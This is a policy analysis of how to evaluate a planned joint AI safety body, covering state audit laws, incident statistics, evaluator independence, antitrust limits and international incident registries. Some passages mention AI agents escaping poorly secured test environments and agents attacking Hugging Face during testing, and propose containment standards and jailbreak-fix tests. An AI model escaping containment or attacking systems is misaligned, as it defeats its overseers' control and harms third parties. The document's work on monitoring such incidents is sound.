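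Illinois is the first American state to require audits. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Paypers dates the audits to the beginning of 2027, which is right only for other parts of the law. A developer that first qualifies as large after the audits begin has 90 days to hire an auditor. The fine for skipping an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is small for companies with revenue above $500 million.

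It isn't clear whether these auditors will check that developers report all their incidents. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the law's obligations in general. But the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a stage before the final version, limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in the next section. An auditor might still check incident reporting indirectly, because developers must follow their own frameworks, which must describe how they identify and respond to critical incidents.

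California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organizations must report on their methods and funding every year, but need not report what they find at developers. From 1 January 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit to register first. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of controls needed to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, an auditor who checks only the Accord's voluntary promises won't have to register.

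Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Accord's first auditors will therefore probably start work before any state has decided what qualifies someone as an auditor.

### The evaluation, step by step

An evaluation of the planned Standards Authority has to begin before the Authority launches. The evaluator first collects at least a year of baseline data on incidents and exposure, from members and non-members, and asks every company to keep its agent logs. The three founders hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so a company that deletes old logs now is deleting data the baseline needs.

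Second, the evaluator must publish an analysis plan before seeing any data from after the launch. The evaluator uses the plan to list the outsiders, choose between ratios and differences, fix the periods to compare, and state the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.

Then come fixed definitions, which the evaluator should try out on real cases. Two people classify the same 100 events without knowing the company or the date. Suppose each calls 20 of them incidents and they agree about 90 events. They would agree about 68 by chance alone, because 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is

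(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

The two lists have only 15 incidents in common, and each person would not count a quarter of the other's incidents, even though people often call a kappa of 0.69 substantial. If a new person takes over halfway through, that disagreement is enough to hide a modest effect or make one appear where there is none, so the definitions need more work.

Estimates should follow a schedule, because repeated testing produces false alarms. An evaluator who tests the accumulating data after each of four quarters, at the 5% level each time, has about a 13% chance of at least one significant result even if the body has no effect. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test needs a significance level of about 1.8%. A permutation test with three members and three outsiders can't produce a p-value below 5%, so early tests on a group that small would be pointless.

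The evaluator publishes a report on the promised date, whatever the result. The report includes the incident counts and exposure data the evaluator used, and a list of what each company withheld.

The last step is revision, since a definition written in 2026 won't suit the agents of 2029. Statistical offices face this problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index, and they measure both baskets for a while. An evaluator can do the same. Suppose that for half a year the old definition gives 40 incidents and a broader new one gives 60, including the same 40. If the next half-year has 54 incidents under the new definition, the old one would have given about

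54 × 40 ÷ 60 = 36.

The link between the two definitions is uncertain. With 60 incidents, the margin of error for the share that meets the old definition runs from about 55% to 79%, so the 36 could be anywhere from 30 to 42. Reclassifying the old records under the new definition is better, but it is possible only if companies kept enough detail. Members and outsiders may also need separate links if they have different kinds of incident.

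### How often?

Models change faster than incident data accumulate. At 40 incidents a year, members would need nearly seven years of data after the body's launch to detect a 30% fall reliably. People making decisions in 2027 can't wait that long, and the result would be an average over models that are no longer in use.

Every quarter, the evaluator could publish incident counts, exposure, the number of warnings shared and the number that led to a change, without making any claim about the body's effect. The evaluator could publish results from a randomised trial of a barrier between test agents and the internet after six months, because the logs are complete and there is no need to wait for anyone to report incidents. It is best to estimate the body's effect once a year, using all the data since the launch and allowing twelve months for late reports.

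An evaluator who pools the years assumes that the body helps equally with every generation of models. It may have helped a lot with agents that got out of poorly secured test environments, but hardly at all with the next generation, which found new ways out. The evaluator should also report each generation separately, even though the margins of error will be wide.

The evaluator can compare models at the same age. If a model caused 12 incidents in 3 million agent-hours during its first 90 days, and its successor caused 15 in 5 million over the same period of its life, the rate fell from 4 per million to 3. Age should be counted from first internal use, not public release, because models can cause incidents during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. This is still only a before-and-after comparison. To help judge whether the body contributed to the fall, the evaluator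 also needs data on models of similar capability and age from developers outside it.

### The data

Companies hold nearly everything that the evaluator needs:

| Item | Who holds it | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Developer, sometimes the victim | For publicised cases only, and not always exact |
| Date of detection | Developer's security staff | Rarely, as in the Medicare case |
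| Severity | Developer and victim | No common scale |
| Model involved | Developer | For some publicised cases |
| Exposure, by type of work | Developer | No regular figures |
| How hard the developer searched for incidents | Developer | Occasional statements |
| Practices adopted, with dates | Developer, later its auditor | Partly, from published policies |
| The same items for outsiders | Each outsider | Mostly not |

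State reporting laws will fill few of these gaps. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, a developer's report contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The state's reporting form also covers whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but not when the developer discovered the incident or any measure of exposure. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public gets only anonymised totals, the first by 1 January 2029.

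Exposure, measured in agent-hours, is the hardest data to get because it reveals how fast a business is growing and how much it tests. But the regression for incident counts doesn't require the true figures. It has a separate constant for each company, so if a company multiplies all its monthly agent-hours by the same secret number, only that constant changes. A company with monthly agent-hours of 10, 12 and 15 million could multiply them by 3.7 and submit 37, 44.4 and 55.5 million without changing the estimated effect.

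Estimating the number of incidents prevented doesn't require true agent-hours either. If members had 30 incidents and the estimated ratio is 0.75, they would have had 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 without the body, so it prevented an estimated 10. The secret number hides a company's size but not its growth. Somebody still has to verify the original figures, and the auditor each company is hiring anyway is a natural choice.

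### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how money can compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

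Illinois law bars an auditor and the developer it audits from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may fear losing next year's contract. As Levi and colleagues note, a separate provision lets the state agency charge large developers a share of its running costs. A similar levy, fixed for several years, could pay for an evaluator whom the developers don't choose.

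The prospect of a future job can affect an evaluator's independence as much as a present fee. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the law as passed forbids them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. The pool of experts is also small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is a report on how California should check developers' claims. Since working on it, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to a California state agency, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but a rule that excluded everyone with such connections might leave nobody qualified.

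Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. If customer data includes the logs of customers' conversations, METR can investigate escapes during testing much better than misuse by customers. Governments can also block access. Reuters reported that the Trump administration had stopped American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, and that it lifted the block on 11 October.

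Evaluators also need to talk to staff, because they depend on engineers to say candidly why they fixed a flaw. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

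Evaluators' rights to publish also vary. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. Those in the upper two don't, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. METR is in the top tier and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest.

Giving companies a veto over publication biases the public record even if every report is honest. Suppose five of ten reviews find improvement and five don't, and companies approve all of the first five but only two of the others. Five of the seven published reports, or 71%, would then show improvement, although only half of the reviews found it. If every evaluation were listed publicly before it began, readers could at least see that three reports were missing.

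A separate team, such as university statisticians, should evaluate the joint body under a contract that neither the body nor its members award. Company auditors would verify the data on site. The team would combine the figures and be free to publish disappointing results.

### What competitors may tell one another

Antitrust law is a further reason to keep members from running the evaluation themselves. Rivals who see each other's agent-hours, test volumes and release plans could use them to compete less. American authorities said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But an evaluation also needs commercial figures, including some from developers outside the body, who do not want to give them to larger competitors.

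A cautious lawyer might ask for conditions like those in American antitrust guidelines for health care. From 1996 the antitrust agencies said they would normally not challenge surveys of prices and costs among health-care providers if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure and none accounted for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer provides that assurance. The Standards Authority's three founders would also be too few to meet the five-contributor minimum.

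With so few companies, even a total can reveal individual companies' incident counts. If the evaluator announces that three members had 60 incidents, a member that had 25 knows that the other two had 35 between them. If one of those two has already published its own count of 20, the first member can work out that the third had 15. The evaluator could publish only the estimated ratio and its margin of error, and let independent reviewers check the company figures in a secure room.

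### Two monitoring schemes for internet companies

Internet companies have already tried both deep, confidential assessments and shallow, public ones.

The Global Network Initiative began in 2008 as an alliance of companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors. Its members promise to protect users when governments demand censorship or personal data. Each company hires an assessor from the Initiative's approved list, at first every two years and later about every three. The assessor examines the company's procedures and a selection of real government demands, and reports in confidence to the Initiative's board, where the companies also have seats. The board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort and improving.

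In the rounds published in 2014, 2016 and 2020, the Initiative's board assessed three, five and eleven companies and was satisfied with all of them. They may all have deserved to pass, but these results can't show which companies improved most, and the Initiative didn't estimate how many users would have been harmed without it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, resigned from the Initiative in October 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It no longer trusted assessments of companies that might be legally forbidden to reveal what the government made them do. An assessor inside an AI company could face the same obstacle if an incident involved classified work.

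The EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech online relied on tests from outside. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it in May 2016 and promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours. In seven rounds up to 2022, each lasting several weeks, campaign groups and some public bodies sent complaints to the companies and recorded what happened. The European Commission published these results:

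| Round | Complaints reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| Late 2017 | 82% | 70% |
| Late 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| Late 2019 | 90% | 71% |
| Spring 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| Spring 2022 | 64% | 64% |

These rounds produced a public series of results that could show decline as well as improvement, which the Initiative's assessments never did. But the first round came months after the companies had signed, so there is no baseline. In 2017 Germany also passed a law threatening social networks with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal posts, which could explain part of the early rise. The groups and companies taking part also changed between rounds.

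The digital-rights groups EDRi and Access Now walked out of the Commission's talks on hate speech in 2016, objecting that the code left companies to police speech under their own terms of service. The monitoring did not address this objection, because no court checked whether the reported posts were illegal. A company that deleted every reported post would have scored 100%. The monitoring rounds also did not measure how much hate speech users saw, which an evaluation of the code's effect would need.

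An evaluator could test from outside whether sharing warnings helps AI companies fix problems faster. It could report the same newly found jailbreak to member and non-member companies through their public channels, and time how long each took to fix it. The evaluator would know how many reports each company received without relying on the companies' own counts. If members had also received the warning through the joint body, faster fixes would be a sign that sharing works, though members may just have larger security teams. Running the test both before and after the body's launch would help separate these explanations.

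### A registry and an international pilot

Two proposals from October 2026 would collect incident reports across borders. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They said the registry should eventually be public, according to Reuters.

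A registry of this kind would count incidents among members and outsiders under one definition, which no existing source does. But without exposure data, it couldn't provide incident rates. If it recorded only significant incidents, there might also be too few to detect even a halving in their number. The same body would write the containment standards and control the data that show whether they work, so it should give an independent evaluator a copy of the data from the first day.

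On 28 October, after a meeting hosted by the leaders of Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting more modestly, with a pilot modelled on aviation. Interested countries would test secure ways of sharing lessons from serious failures and near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The Norwegian and Finnish initiative began with a statement that 21 countries signed at first and nine more soon afterwards. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign.

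Aviation has a useful precedent for who should hold incident reports. Since 1976 American pilots have sent accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes the names before the aviation regulator sees them. Pilots report more freely as a result. But an evaluator can't work out an airline's incident rate from reports that don't identify the airline, and NASA warns against using the number of reports to judge how common a problem is. A trial reporting system for AI could replace each developer's name with a code and let a separate custodian keep the key, so that an evaluator could tell the safety body's members from other developers without learning who they were.

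The pilot couldn't measure an effect by comparing participating countries with others, because the same few developers supply all of them. A warning that reaches OpenAI through Singapore also protects its customers in Brazil. The pilot could still test whether reporting works. Organisers could take a random sample of incidents from participating companies' logs and check how many were reported to the shared system, how quickly, and which of the necessary details the reports included.

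Developers will hold back information if regulators can use their reports against them. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict how authorities can use voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement. Piper Alderman notes that the government's 10 November plans for AI legislation omit these protections, though the government accepted a review's recommendation to explore them. The plans include independent evaluation of models and compulsory incident reporting. Such a law could change how many incidents get recorded, so an evaluator should sample developers' logs before it takes effect.
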